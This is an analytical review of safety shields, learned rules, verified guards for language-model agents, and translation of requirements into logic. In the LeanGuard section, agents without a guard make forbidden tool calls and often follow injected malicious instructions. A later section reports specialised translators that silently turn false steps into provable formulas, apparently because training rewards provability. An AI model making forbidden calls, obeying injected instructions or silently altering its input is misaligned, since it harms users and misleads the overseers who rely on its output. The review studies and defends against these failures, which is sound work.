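Collecting the data can be dangerous. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield as the robot explores. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield blocks the action, so the robot may never gather the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield allows the action, so the robot gathers more data, but the true risk may be as high as 30 per cent.

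In 2022, Waga and colleagues took the optimistic approach. Their dynamic shield learns an automaton from the robot's experience during training and blocks actions that resemble those that led to trouble before. It allows actions the robot has never tried, because blocking them would prevent necessary exploration. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events, but it could not guarantee any limit on them. As in the later work, engineers supplied the safety rule itself.

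### When the rule is learned too

Suppose the hospital learns both the model and the rule. Let δ_M be the chance that the set of models does not contain the true one. Let e be an upper bound on the shielded robot's false-acceptance rate, and δ_R the chance that misleading evidence about the rule made e too low.

With probability at least 1 − δ_M − δ_R, neither inference has failed. By the two-term inequality, the robot then breaks the intended rule on at most a fraction p + e of trips. In the remaining cases, assume that every trip is a violation. Together this gives

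P(the next trip breaks the intended rule) ≤ p + e + δ_M + δ_R.

As with Adams's theorem, the errors need not be independent, so the sum still holds if the engineers learned the model and the rule from the same logs.

Suppose p is 0.5 per cent, δ_M and δ_R are 1 per cent each, and the false-acceptance rate measured on an earlier controller is at most 0.1 per cent. If the shielded robot meets the gaps in the rule no more often than that controller did, the bound is 2.6 per cent. If the factor C is 20, e rises to 2 per cent and the bound to 4.5 per cent. Unlike the other terms, the 2 per cent for failed inferences (δ_M plus δ_R) is the chance that the engineers had unlucky data, which would affect every trip at once. They might therefore prefer to report, with 98 per cent confidence, that at most 0.6 per cent of trips break the intended rule, or 2.5 per cent if C is 20.

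The part about the model is much easier to improve than the part about the rule. In the late-braking example, lowering δ_M from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes only about 23 per cent more simulator runs for the same upper limit on sliding. A low false-acceptance rate is harder to show because people have to supply the verdicts. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a nurse would have to judge 4,603 random trips without finding a false acceptance. For 0.01 per cent, she would have to judge about 46,000.

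However, if the nurse judges the shielded robot's own trips, she will notice violations of either kind. If she finds none in 4,603 trips, she has shown that the total rate is below 0.1 per cent without any theorem about shields. The theorem is most useful before such trips exist. It covers every controller that the shield allows, even a half-trained one, so the limit p applies from the first trip and still holds after each retraining, when only e needs new evidence. The theorem also helps if violations of the learned rule are too dangerous to test in a corridor but easy to reproduce in a simulator.

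### Rules from people who stop the robot

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn a rule from a person who watches runs of a controller and whose only feedback is to stop each run that becomes unsafe. The program records the state at each stop and uses conformal prediction to draw a region around these states that should contain most future states where the person would stop a run.

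Suppose there are 25 recorded stops. For each, the program measures the distance to the nearest other stop, then sorts the 25 distances. If at most 10 per cent of future stops may fall outside the forbidden region, the program takes the 24th smallest distance as its radius and forbids every state within that radius of a recorded stop. The guarantee holds on average over possible data sets, for any measure of distance, though a poor measure causes more false alarms. To reduce these, the researchers also consider how close a state is to states from safe runs.

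This limits false acceptances directly, unlike a PAC bound that counts both kinds of error together. If a fraction β of runs become unsafe and the program may miss a fraction ε of those, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. (This β is a single rate for the controller, not the worst-case risk of a state.)

In one test, a simulated quadcopter flew towards a goal among obstacles that its controller had no data on, and 52 per cent of flights ended in a collision. With ε at 10 per cent, at most 5.2 per cent of flights should crash without a warning. The software stopped each flight on collision, so this test did not depend on human judgement. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. The warning system learned from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, using only camera images. Its average miss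 rate stayed below the chosen ε.

The most informative result came when Feldman and colleagues used the learned region to change how the quadcopter flew. They compared several methods in the obstacle course, with 50 flights each:

| Method | Flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Original controller | 52% |
| Planner made to avoid the learned region | 32% |
| Planner with a milder penalty for entering it | 30% |
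| Original controller, with a backup that steers towards recorded safe flights | 14% |

The planner required to avoid the region closely resembled a controller verified against the learned rule, and it still crashed on 32 per cent of flights. Its collisions moved to the corners of the obstacles, where the region had gaps. Feldman and colleagues explain that the region, by design, covers none of the new errors a controller makes when avoiding it. The original controller should have crashed without a warning on at most 5.2 per cent of flights on average, so C was probably 6 or more. The backup worked better because the quadcopter kept its original controller until it received a warning, so the warnings stayed calibrated. No theorem guarantees that the backup will avoid a crash after a warning.

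The warnings also depend on where the stops came from. When all the example flights started on one side of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other. When a quarter of the example flights started on that other side, the miss rate stayed close to the intended 5 per cent. People can also disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest making a separate region for each person and checking whether it covers the other's stops. If it doesn't, the robot can avoid both regions. At the hospital, this check would reveal a disagreement between a nurse and an engineer about flashing lights, provided that both had watched a robot pass under one.

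### A monitor that may be perfect

The calculations so far add the errors. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers may multiply them, which gives a much lower figure. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that its design might contain no faults.

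It would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems. Some situations are difficult for both, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. But a system is either free of faults or not, whatever the situation. Let p_A be the chance that system A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that system B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Therefore

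P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step assumes that A is equally likely to fail on this demand whether or not B is imperfect. With p_A = 1 in 1,000 and p_B = 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest a value of 1 in 100,000, which doubles the bound. They also extend the result to a monitor that raises an alarm when a complex system behaves unsafely, which is close to what a shield does.

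A learned rule causes problems for a formally verified shield, which otherwise looks like a good candidate for B. Perfection here means never failing at what the system should do, so a shield that flawlessly enforces the wrong rule is imperfect. The hospital therefore needs the probability that its rule has no false acceptances. A PAC bound does not supply this, because it only limits the error rate, and a rule that errs once in a million trips is still imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby similarly conclude that engineers should treat the match between a monitored property and the event of interest as a matter of reliability rather than perfection, because it varies from case to case. A probability distribution over candidate rules can supply the probability that the rule has no false acceptances, but the result depends on what the engineers believed before they saw the data.

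Training causes the other problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance (p_B) that the rule has a gap. Without a gap, the trained controller attempts something the hospital forbids on 0.1 per cent of trips. With a gap, the controller learns to use it during training and does so on 5 per cent of trips. The controller's average failure rate is then 0.59 per cent, and multiplying this by p_B gives 0.059 per cent. The true probability that both fail is 10 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is more than eight times as high. The condition fails because the controller fails more often when the rule is imperfect. Without the condition, the engineers can claim only that the probability of both failing is no more than the smaller of the two probabilities, here 0.59 per cent.

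They could come closer to meeting the condition by training the controller without the shield and inferring the rule from separate data. Even then, the controller and the rule may reflect the same misunderstanding. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. An independent sensor system detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored such signals unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both faults to the same mistaken idea of when a fuel computer counts as healthy. They recommend monitors that check properties from the overall safety argument, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks, instead of the requirements of individual components.

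A monitor can also do harm while working exactly as specified. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented it from rejecting correct data.

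### A verified guard for software agents

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies a shield to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, for example to refund an order or change a flight. The system checks each call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language with machine-checkable proofs. It blocks a call if no rule permits it, if it breaks any requirement, or if the information needed to decide is missing. The researchers proved that every call the system allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy.

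For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a language model drafted formal rules from policies written in ordinary text, and people reviewed and corrected them. The resulting 45 rules, in 583 lines, cover only the parts of the policies that software can enforce on tool calls. Sankar and colleagues state that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made in translating the policies into rules.

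They tested five models on these tasks. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with LeanGuard they carried out none. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a guard and 70.9 per cent when LeanGuard explained why it had blocked a call. That difference was not statistically significant. When LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, the figure was 68.9 per cent. Two rules were stricter than the written policy, and 164 calls failed only because of them.

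Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each conversation broke the written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without a guard and 6.5 per cent with LeanGuard and explanations. Apparent violations of the written policy therefore fell by only a third, while violations of the formal policy fell to zero. The model's figures are rough because it made mistakes. It flagged 18 cases in which LeanGuard had correctly allowed roaming because the customer's phone was abroad. But the audit of the flagged conversations also found requirements missing from the formal policy.

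In a separate test with malicious instructions, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. The policy in this test did not let agents change records, which also made many legitimate tasks impossible, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such changes, their success rate stayed at about 75 per cent, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop attacks that do harm through what the agent writes to the customer.

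The guarantee also assumes that every important call passes through LeanGuard and that the information it receives is true. For example, some rules require the customer's consent. In the customer-service experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records of consent. If a record wrongly shows that a customer agreed to an exchange, LeanGuard may allow the exchange without contradicting the theorem.

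## Experiments on translating written requirements into logic

LeanGuard's formal policy was translated from ordinary text, and an audit found requirements missing from the policy even though people had reviewed the translation. Conformal calibration can limit a translator's average error rate, but an engineer verifies a system against one particular formula and needs to know whether that formula is too weak or merely too strict. In several experiments from 2026, researchers compared machine-written formulas with expert judgement or a reference answer, and some recorded whether errors made the formulas too weak or too strict.

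### Choosing a formula by its strength

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, describe how to pick a sufficient formula from several that a language model has proposed. Their example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The model offers four readings of what each request must have:

- a certificate that identifies the client, and a signed token that authorises payments
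- a certificate, and an approved network address
- a certificate
- any valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate

A solver, a program that decides whether one formula implies another, orders these formulas by strength. "Certificate and token" and "certificate and address" both imply "certificate", which implies "any credential". Acar and Goldweber call the result an entailment graph, which has an edge from each formula to every weaker one it implies.

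The program then moves from strong formulas to weaker ones. At each edge from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v, it queries a language model, used as an oracle, about whether the cases that only v allows (v ∧ ¬u) still meet the requirement. If u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when all of these cases meet the requirement, because u already allows every other case that v allows.

The answers depend on the context. Suppose the service takes card payments over an open network. No list of approved addresses can cover all legitimate customers, so the solver rules out "certificate and address". The search starts from "certificate and token" and tests whether the token can be dropped. The oracle's answer is no, because the card industry's security standard requires proof of authorisation for payments specifically, and the search ends with "certificate and token" unchanged.

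Suppose instead that the company wants two independent layers of authentication. Both of the strongest formulas qualify, and neither would qualify without its second layer, so the program accepts either one. A similar search in the other direction finds the strongest formula that the requirement guarantees, which is "certificate". Systems that combine certificates with some other second layer fall between the two results. The company can settle these cases by deciding whether any independent second layer is acceptable.

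Acar and Goldweber prove that every formula the search selects is sufficient if the oracle is sound, meaning that it never accepts a step it should refuse. The search starts from a formula that forbids everything, which is trivially sufficient, and each accepted step preserves sufficiency. The result holds however poor the candidates are, but if they are poor, the search may never move past its starting formula. The program should then report that it found no sufficient formula.

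Wrong refusals do not affect safety either, because they stop the search early, at a formula stricter than necessary. Only a wrong acceptance can lead the search to a formula that is too weak.

### Results on cloud-computing rules

Acar and Goldweber of Amazon Web Services tested the method on 64 written rules for configuring the company's cloud resources. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten formulas for each rule. All ten were equivalent for 44 rules, so the choice of formula mattered only for the other 20. The researchers deployed configurations that obeyed each rule and others that broke it, to see how the cloud service handled them. An expert then judged the selections.

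| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote, which picks the largest group of equivalent formulas, made unsafe choices 25 per cent of the time. Self-consistency, in which a language model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest, did so 10 per cent of the time. One rule required logging for all methods of a web interface. Four of the ten formulas meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". Majority vote would choose the first meaning, which accepts an interface with no methods configured, although Amazon counts that as a violation.

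In the last row of the table, the same model judged each formula as a whole, and the program took the weakest one that passed. Again 25 per cent of the choices were unsafe, and in three cases the model accepted a formula but rejected a stronger one that implied it. The solver has no information about what the rule's author meant, but it can break one hard question into several easier ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues had found that a formal step alone did not make a robot more likely to do what people asked, but in this experiment formal reasoning seems to have improved the inference of the rule itself.

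However, with only 20 cases, zero failures is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 14 per cent. The comparison with the version that has no graph is also inconclusive. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, all five failures would still come from the same method about one time in 16.

### How far the oracle can be trusted

A larger study covered 152 further statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. A language model flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspicious, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three, the oracle had accepted a step it should have refused. Two of these concerned the same encryption setting, which must read "ENABLED". The oracle also accepted "enabled", which does not turn encryption on. Three is a lower bound on the number of such errors, because the researchers did not inspect the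 other 139 selections and the same model served as the oracle and flagged the cases.

In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was sufficient, but the program selected one anyway. The theorem covers poor candidates, but the software skipped a step that the proof requires by assuming that the strongest candidates were sufficient instead of asking the oracle. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as refusals to answer, which gives a safety rate of at most 98 per cent. If they count as unsafe, the rate is at most 91.4 per cent. Adding the missing step may not fully solve the problem, because the search would start by asking the oracle whether a whole formula is sufficient, and the oracle answered that kind of question badly without the graph.

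The researchers also measured the soundness of the oracle on the 30 steps it accepted in the 20-case study. Using the expert's formula as the standard, a solver found that 22 steps were right and one was wrong. It could not decide the other seven because some of the context existed only in English. The error rate among the 23 decided steps was about 4 per cent, but if they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. When asked each question five times, the oracle gave the same answer every time on 86 per cent of questions, but this shows only that it is consistent.

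An oracle can be consistent and still misread the requirement. Acar and Goldweber note that the theorem then guarantees safety under the oracle's reading, not the intended one. The inheritance argument therefore still applies, but the assumption is narrower because people have to trust the oracle's acceptances but not its refusals or the model that wrote the candidates.

### When strictness is unsafe

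Extra strictness is harmless only in a formula that a verifier enforces. A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may expect, and a postcondition, which describes the output it must then produce. Suppose a program sorts medicine orders by urgency. If the postcondition also requires equally urgent orders to stay in order of arrival, it is too strict, but any program that meets it still sorts correctly. If the precondition requires that no two orders be equally urgent, the proof doesn't cover lists with ties, and the program may do anything on those lists.

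Making a precondition stricter therefore makes the whole specification weaker. Acar and Goldweber draw the same distinction between formulas that someone enforces, which must imply the intended formula, and formulas that someone only relies on, which the intended formula must imply.

LeetProof is a system that turns a description of a programming task into a specification, a program and a proof. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) compared its specifications for 188 tasks with reference answers from the VERINA benchmark. They report that 97.4 per cent matched the intent of the description. Of the five that did not, two had postconditions with an unnecessary tie-breaking rule. The other three were wrong, and Feng and colleagues describe all three as too strict. Two of those three errors were in preconditions, and a precondition that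 is too strict can leave real inputs outside the proof.

The 97.4 per cent depends partly on the researchers' own judgement. They established that 150 of the specifications, about 80 per cent, were logically equivalent to the reference answers. They inspected the other 38 by hand and judged 33 acceptable, 16 of them because the reference answer was faulty. The VERINA team has since acknowledged and addressed 15 of those 16 faults, which supports the higher figure.

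LeetProof checks its specifications with property-based testing, in which software generates many random cases and looks for one that breaks a stated property. The language model supplies about ten example inputs with their correct outputs. For each example, the software checks that the precondition allows the input, that the postcondition accepts the correct output, and that the postcondition accepts no other output. One draft specification stated that if the program answers "true", the list is a rotated sorted list. The third check rejected this draft because a program that always answers "false" would satisfy it.

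These tests caught two of the seven errors that a language-model judge had let through. They missed the three wrong specifications because the model's own examples happened to satisfy the mistaken limits. The third check also assumes that each input has a single correct output, so engineers could not use it for a hospital robot, which can make the same delivery in many acceptable ways.

The tests revealed more when Feng and colleagues applied them to published benchmarks. In VERINA, the tests exposed 13 faults in nine minutes, and an automated prover helped to find three more. In CLEVER, they exposed 18 faults among 161 entries. Of these 34 faults, 28 were postconditions so weak that a verifier would have accepted wrong programs. VERINA's reference answers were faulty more often (8.5 per cent) than LeetProof's own specifications. A translator's score on such a benchmark therefore depends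 partly on how closely it matches faulty reference answers.

### Disagreement between repeated translations

Most written requirements have no reference answer. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, look for ambiguity by having a language model translate the same sentence into logic five times. For each pair of formulas, a solver searches for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. Their system, VERIMED, found such disagreements in 12 of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

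Some disagreements between translations came from real defects in the text. One requirement limited air in the blood line to 0.2 millilitres for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next limited it to 0.3 millilitres for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min, which both ranges include. An engineer can resolve this quickly once the solver has produced the case.

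VERIMED instead has the language model rewrite the sentence until all five translations agree, and then shows the result to the user. The translations eventually agreed for all 12 requirements. For the air limit, the model applied the lower limit at exactly 200, which happens to be the cautious choice. Another requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The five translations of the rewritten version agree, but it requires "exactly the set rate" and drops the option of a set volume.

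Agreement on the other 52 requirements shows only that the model translated each one the same way five times. The formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they cannot fully express that a pump must stop and remain stopped. All five translations have this limitation, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

Hall and Eiers also translated the formulas back into English and then into logic again, and recovered an equivalent formula for all 64 requirements. This check is limited because it starts from the formula, so if the first translation was wrong, a perfect round trip reproduces the error. Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence would be more useful, but someone has to judge the match. *SemantEq* (2026) cites a case in mathematics where an automated judge of back-translations disagreed widely with people who reviewed the same statements.

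Checking requirements for contradictions can miss errors in them. Hall and Eiers altered each of the 64 requirements, one at a time, and every altered set was still consistent, including one that reversed the machine's response to dialysis fluid that was too cool. They detected 63 of the 64 changes, but only by comparing the new formulas with those for the original requirements, a comparison that isn't available to someone translating a requirement for the first time.

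### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Proving the translated formula is not a reliable test of the translation either. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. The correct formula states that there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). If a translator swaps "there is" and "for every", the formula states that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, since x can be y itself. A proof assistant will accept the one-line proof, but the original theorem remains unproved.

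Mohammad and Sheikh tested how well various checks catch mistranslations, most of which the researchers had planted themselves. Rejecting every formula that a prover could not prove caught 41.2 per cent of them, so many of the mistranslated statements were still provable. A language-model judge caught 63.3 per cent. Both checks had a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

A translator can also correct a mistake in its input without reporting it, so that a false statement becomes a true formula. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. After the altered steps were translated, an automated prover tried to prove or refute each formula.

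In one such step, x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had changed the correct value, 45, to 51. A translator called Kimina treated x as a real number when it translated the correct step, but declared x to be a natural number when it translated the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

Cornish and colleagues tested four translators trained specifically for this task and four general-purpose models. All the specialised translators often silently corrected false steps, while the general-purpose models did this much less often. Goedel, the specialised translator that handled correct steps best, also silently corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers suspect that the specialised translators' training causes this, because it rewards them for producing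 statements that a prover can prove.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 per cent) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 per cent). The most likely cause was a loop that revised each formula until the proof assistant could process it. While fixing formal errors, the loop sometimes removed the student's error too, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

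People check proofs to find errors, and they check requirements for the same reason. If the translator silently corrects a mistake in the hospital's handbook, the robot will follow the corrected rule while the staff follow the original, and the verifier will report no problem.

### Whether agreement between models is independent evidence

Checking whether translations agree protects against independent errors, but not against errors they all share. Suppose the model mistranslates 5 per cent of sentences every time because of their wording, and each translation of any other sentence has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A single translation is then wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five translations is wrong just over 5 per cent of the time, and adding more translations cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

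Using a different model as a judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examines this using mathematical problems that have exactly one answer. If a prover can prove the formal version of such a problem with two different answers, the translation must be wrong. Two model judges reviewed about 225 statements that had failed this check. Both judged 187 unfaithful, but both passed 17 as faithful. After being told that two answers were provable, they reversed their verdicts on all 17.

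Here a proof did supply new information about a specification, because it produced a consequence that nobody could have intended. This was possible because people knew, independently of the translation, that the problem had one answer.

Human reviewers can share the models' mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), two model judges and a majority of human reviewers agreed on 54 of 59 formal statements. In one of those 54, the formula assumed more about an infinite series than the source did. Both model judges and two of the three reviewers had accepted it, and only a later check with a proof assistant revealed the error.

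Disagreement between translations is therefore better evidence than agreement. When two translations differ, at least one is not what the author meant, and a solver can produce a case where they give different results. When they agree, the remaining doubt is mostly about errors they share, and reducing that doubt takes a different kind of evidence. For the dispute over "ENABLED", that evidence was Amazon's list of permitted values. Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the oracle such lists would have prevented all three of its confirmed errors, but they have not tested this.

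## Studies of whether people can check a formal specification

People may also be able to supply evidence about a learned rule by reading it. Researchers often claim this but have rarely tested it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited relevant social science, and none reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

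### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Participants judged rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which can refer to quantities, such as positions, and to intervals of time. A simple STL rule might require a player to stay below row 5 from step 0 to step 20 and reach column 3 at some point between steps 10 and 20.

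After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 combinations of a map and a rule. They chose from three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, some plan that obeys it loses, or no plan can obey it. Participants earned about 67 cents for each correct answer.

Participants' average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, but half the rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule would score about 50 per cent. The 45 per cent somewhat understates how well participants could tell good rules from bad, because rejecting a bad rule for the wrong reason counted as an error. But participants erred towards approval, and were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding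 one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one.

Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. They were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were very confident whether or not they were right.

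In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps. They gave 55 people a similar game with longer rules and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group only studied each rule. The other participants had to draw traces that obeyed the rule before answering, either three winning traces to approve it or one losing trace to reject it. For some of these participants, software checked that the traces obeyed the rule.

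| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the rule only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew traces, no check | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew traces, software check | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The bias towards approval did not recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rule was valid.

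Drawing traces may have helped so little because people often drew the wrong ones. Without the software check, 34 per cent of the traces broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Also, three winning traces cannot show that the rule excludes every losing one. One participant used a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and asked whether the rule would stop it.

### How much an approval is worth

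In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a strong bias towards approval in a different setting. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition that a language model had written as a one-line check. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

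Suppose a reviewer of learned rules did equally well and 100 of every 1,000 rules were wrong. The reviewer would approve 666 of the 900 right rules and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7 per cent of the approved rules would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the rules before the review. In this example, the review adds a little evidence that an approved rule is right.

A second reviewer would be little help with mistakes that nearly everyone misses. One function in the study returns the elements common to two lists, without repeats. The incorrect postcondition looked plausible but kept the repeats from the first list. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. At those rates, if 10 per cent of rules were wrong before review, 9.8 per cent of the approved rules would still be wrong.

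A single example, the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], exposes this error. The function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Those who judged a postcondition wrong had usually worked through a case in which it failed, often to confirm a suspicion.

Explanations in English did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers made worse judgements when a comment left out one of the postcondition's requirements than when the comment was exact, and they were more confident with the incomplete comment than with no comment.

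### Misreadings of temporal logic

People's mistakes with temporal logic follow patterns. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. When translating formulas into English, the researchers got 15 per cent wrong and the students 23 to 24 per cent. Translating English into formulas was harder, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong and the students 47 per cent. This favours learned specifications, because people have to read them but not write them.

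Many students thought that "red until green" allows the light to stay red forever, but in LTL the light must eventually turn green. Another common error was leaving out "always". Without its □, the hospital's formula would be "steady red → ¬enter", which applies only to the first moment of a trip. When asked for a formula stating that a light is red at exactly one moment, some researchers wrote that it is eventually red and never red afterwards, which doesn't rule out earlier red moments.

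A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included people attending a research symposium on temporal logic for finite traces. The table gives error rates for them and for two groups of students.

| Group | Judging whether a trace fits a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students taught the logic (2024) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
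| Symposium attendees | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the attendees were short of time, so the table cannot show that students outperform experts. But every group made its fewest errors when judging single traces. A nurse's task could be even easier, because she can decide whether a run is acceptable without reading a formula.

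### A readable summary checked against the policy

A translation into English is useful only if it is accurate. If someone told the ward manager that the robot "stops at red lights", she would approve, even though the robot would still roll under a flashing one. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that checks its own summaries of access-control policies, which determine who may use which files in a cloud-computing account. A language model's unchecked explanation would be a poor substitute, because when Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models whether a policy would allow particular requests, the models were right only 59 to 68 per cent of the time.

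PolicySummarizer works in four steps:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. From the automaton it extracts a regular expression, a pattern that describes the names of all the files people may reach. The pattern is exact but can be very long. For a musician's policy that shared some songs and lyrics, it had over 4,000 characters.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern. For the musician, the result fitted on one line: files ending in "mp3" in one folder and files ending in "txt" in another.
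4. The tool counts the names that both patterns accept and divides by the number that at least one of them accepts. If the result is below a threshold that the user has chosen, the tool discards the short pattern and shows the long one.

The last step is called model counting. The tool counts paths through automata instead of listing the names, but it needs a limit on name length, which was 100 characters for Amazon's policies. If a policy allows 100 names, and the summary includes 98 of them plus 2 that the policy forbids, the score is 98/102, or about 96 per cent. A threshold of 100 per cent guarantees that the summary is exact for all names up to the length limit.

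A lower threshold guarantees much less than one might expect, because the score weights every possible name equally. Suppose a policy allows every name that starts with "reports/" and the single file "payroll.csv". More than 10¹⁸⁰ names of up to 100 characters start with "reports/", so a summary that left out the payroll file would still pass a threshold of 99.99 per cent. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 100 per cent for high-stakes reviews. Of 546 summaries of Amazon policies, 497 were exact, but 27 had almost nothing in common with the policy. With a 100 per cent threshold, users would see the long pattern for the 49 policies without an exact summary.

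Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool on 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers. In one task, participants audited a policy in which several narrow permissions distracted from a broad one that opened every storage folder. They had to list everything the policy allowed and name a file outside the reports folder that people could reach. In the other task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed which files had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The versions looked different but had the same meaning, so the correct answer was "none" for both lists.

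| Question | Correct from the policy's code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything allowed | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name an accessible file outside the reports folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List files that became accessible | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List files that became inaccessible | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically significant. Participants always used the code first and the tool second, on the same policies, so some of the improvement could come from practice. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues assumed that the whole improvement in the second row came from practice, which would mean that 6 of the 12 people who had been wrong on that question corrected themselves without help. If half of the people who were wrong on the last question had done the same, accuracy would have risen from 39 to about 70 per cent. It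 actually rose to 93 per cent.

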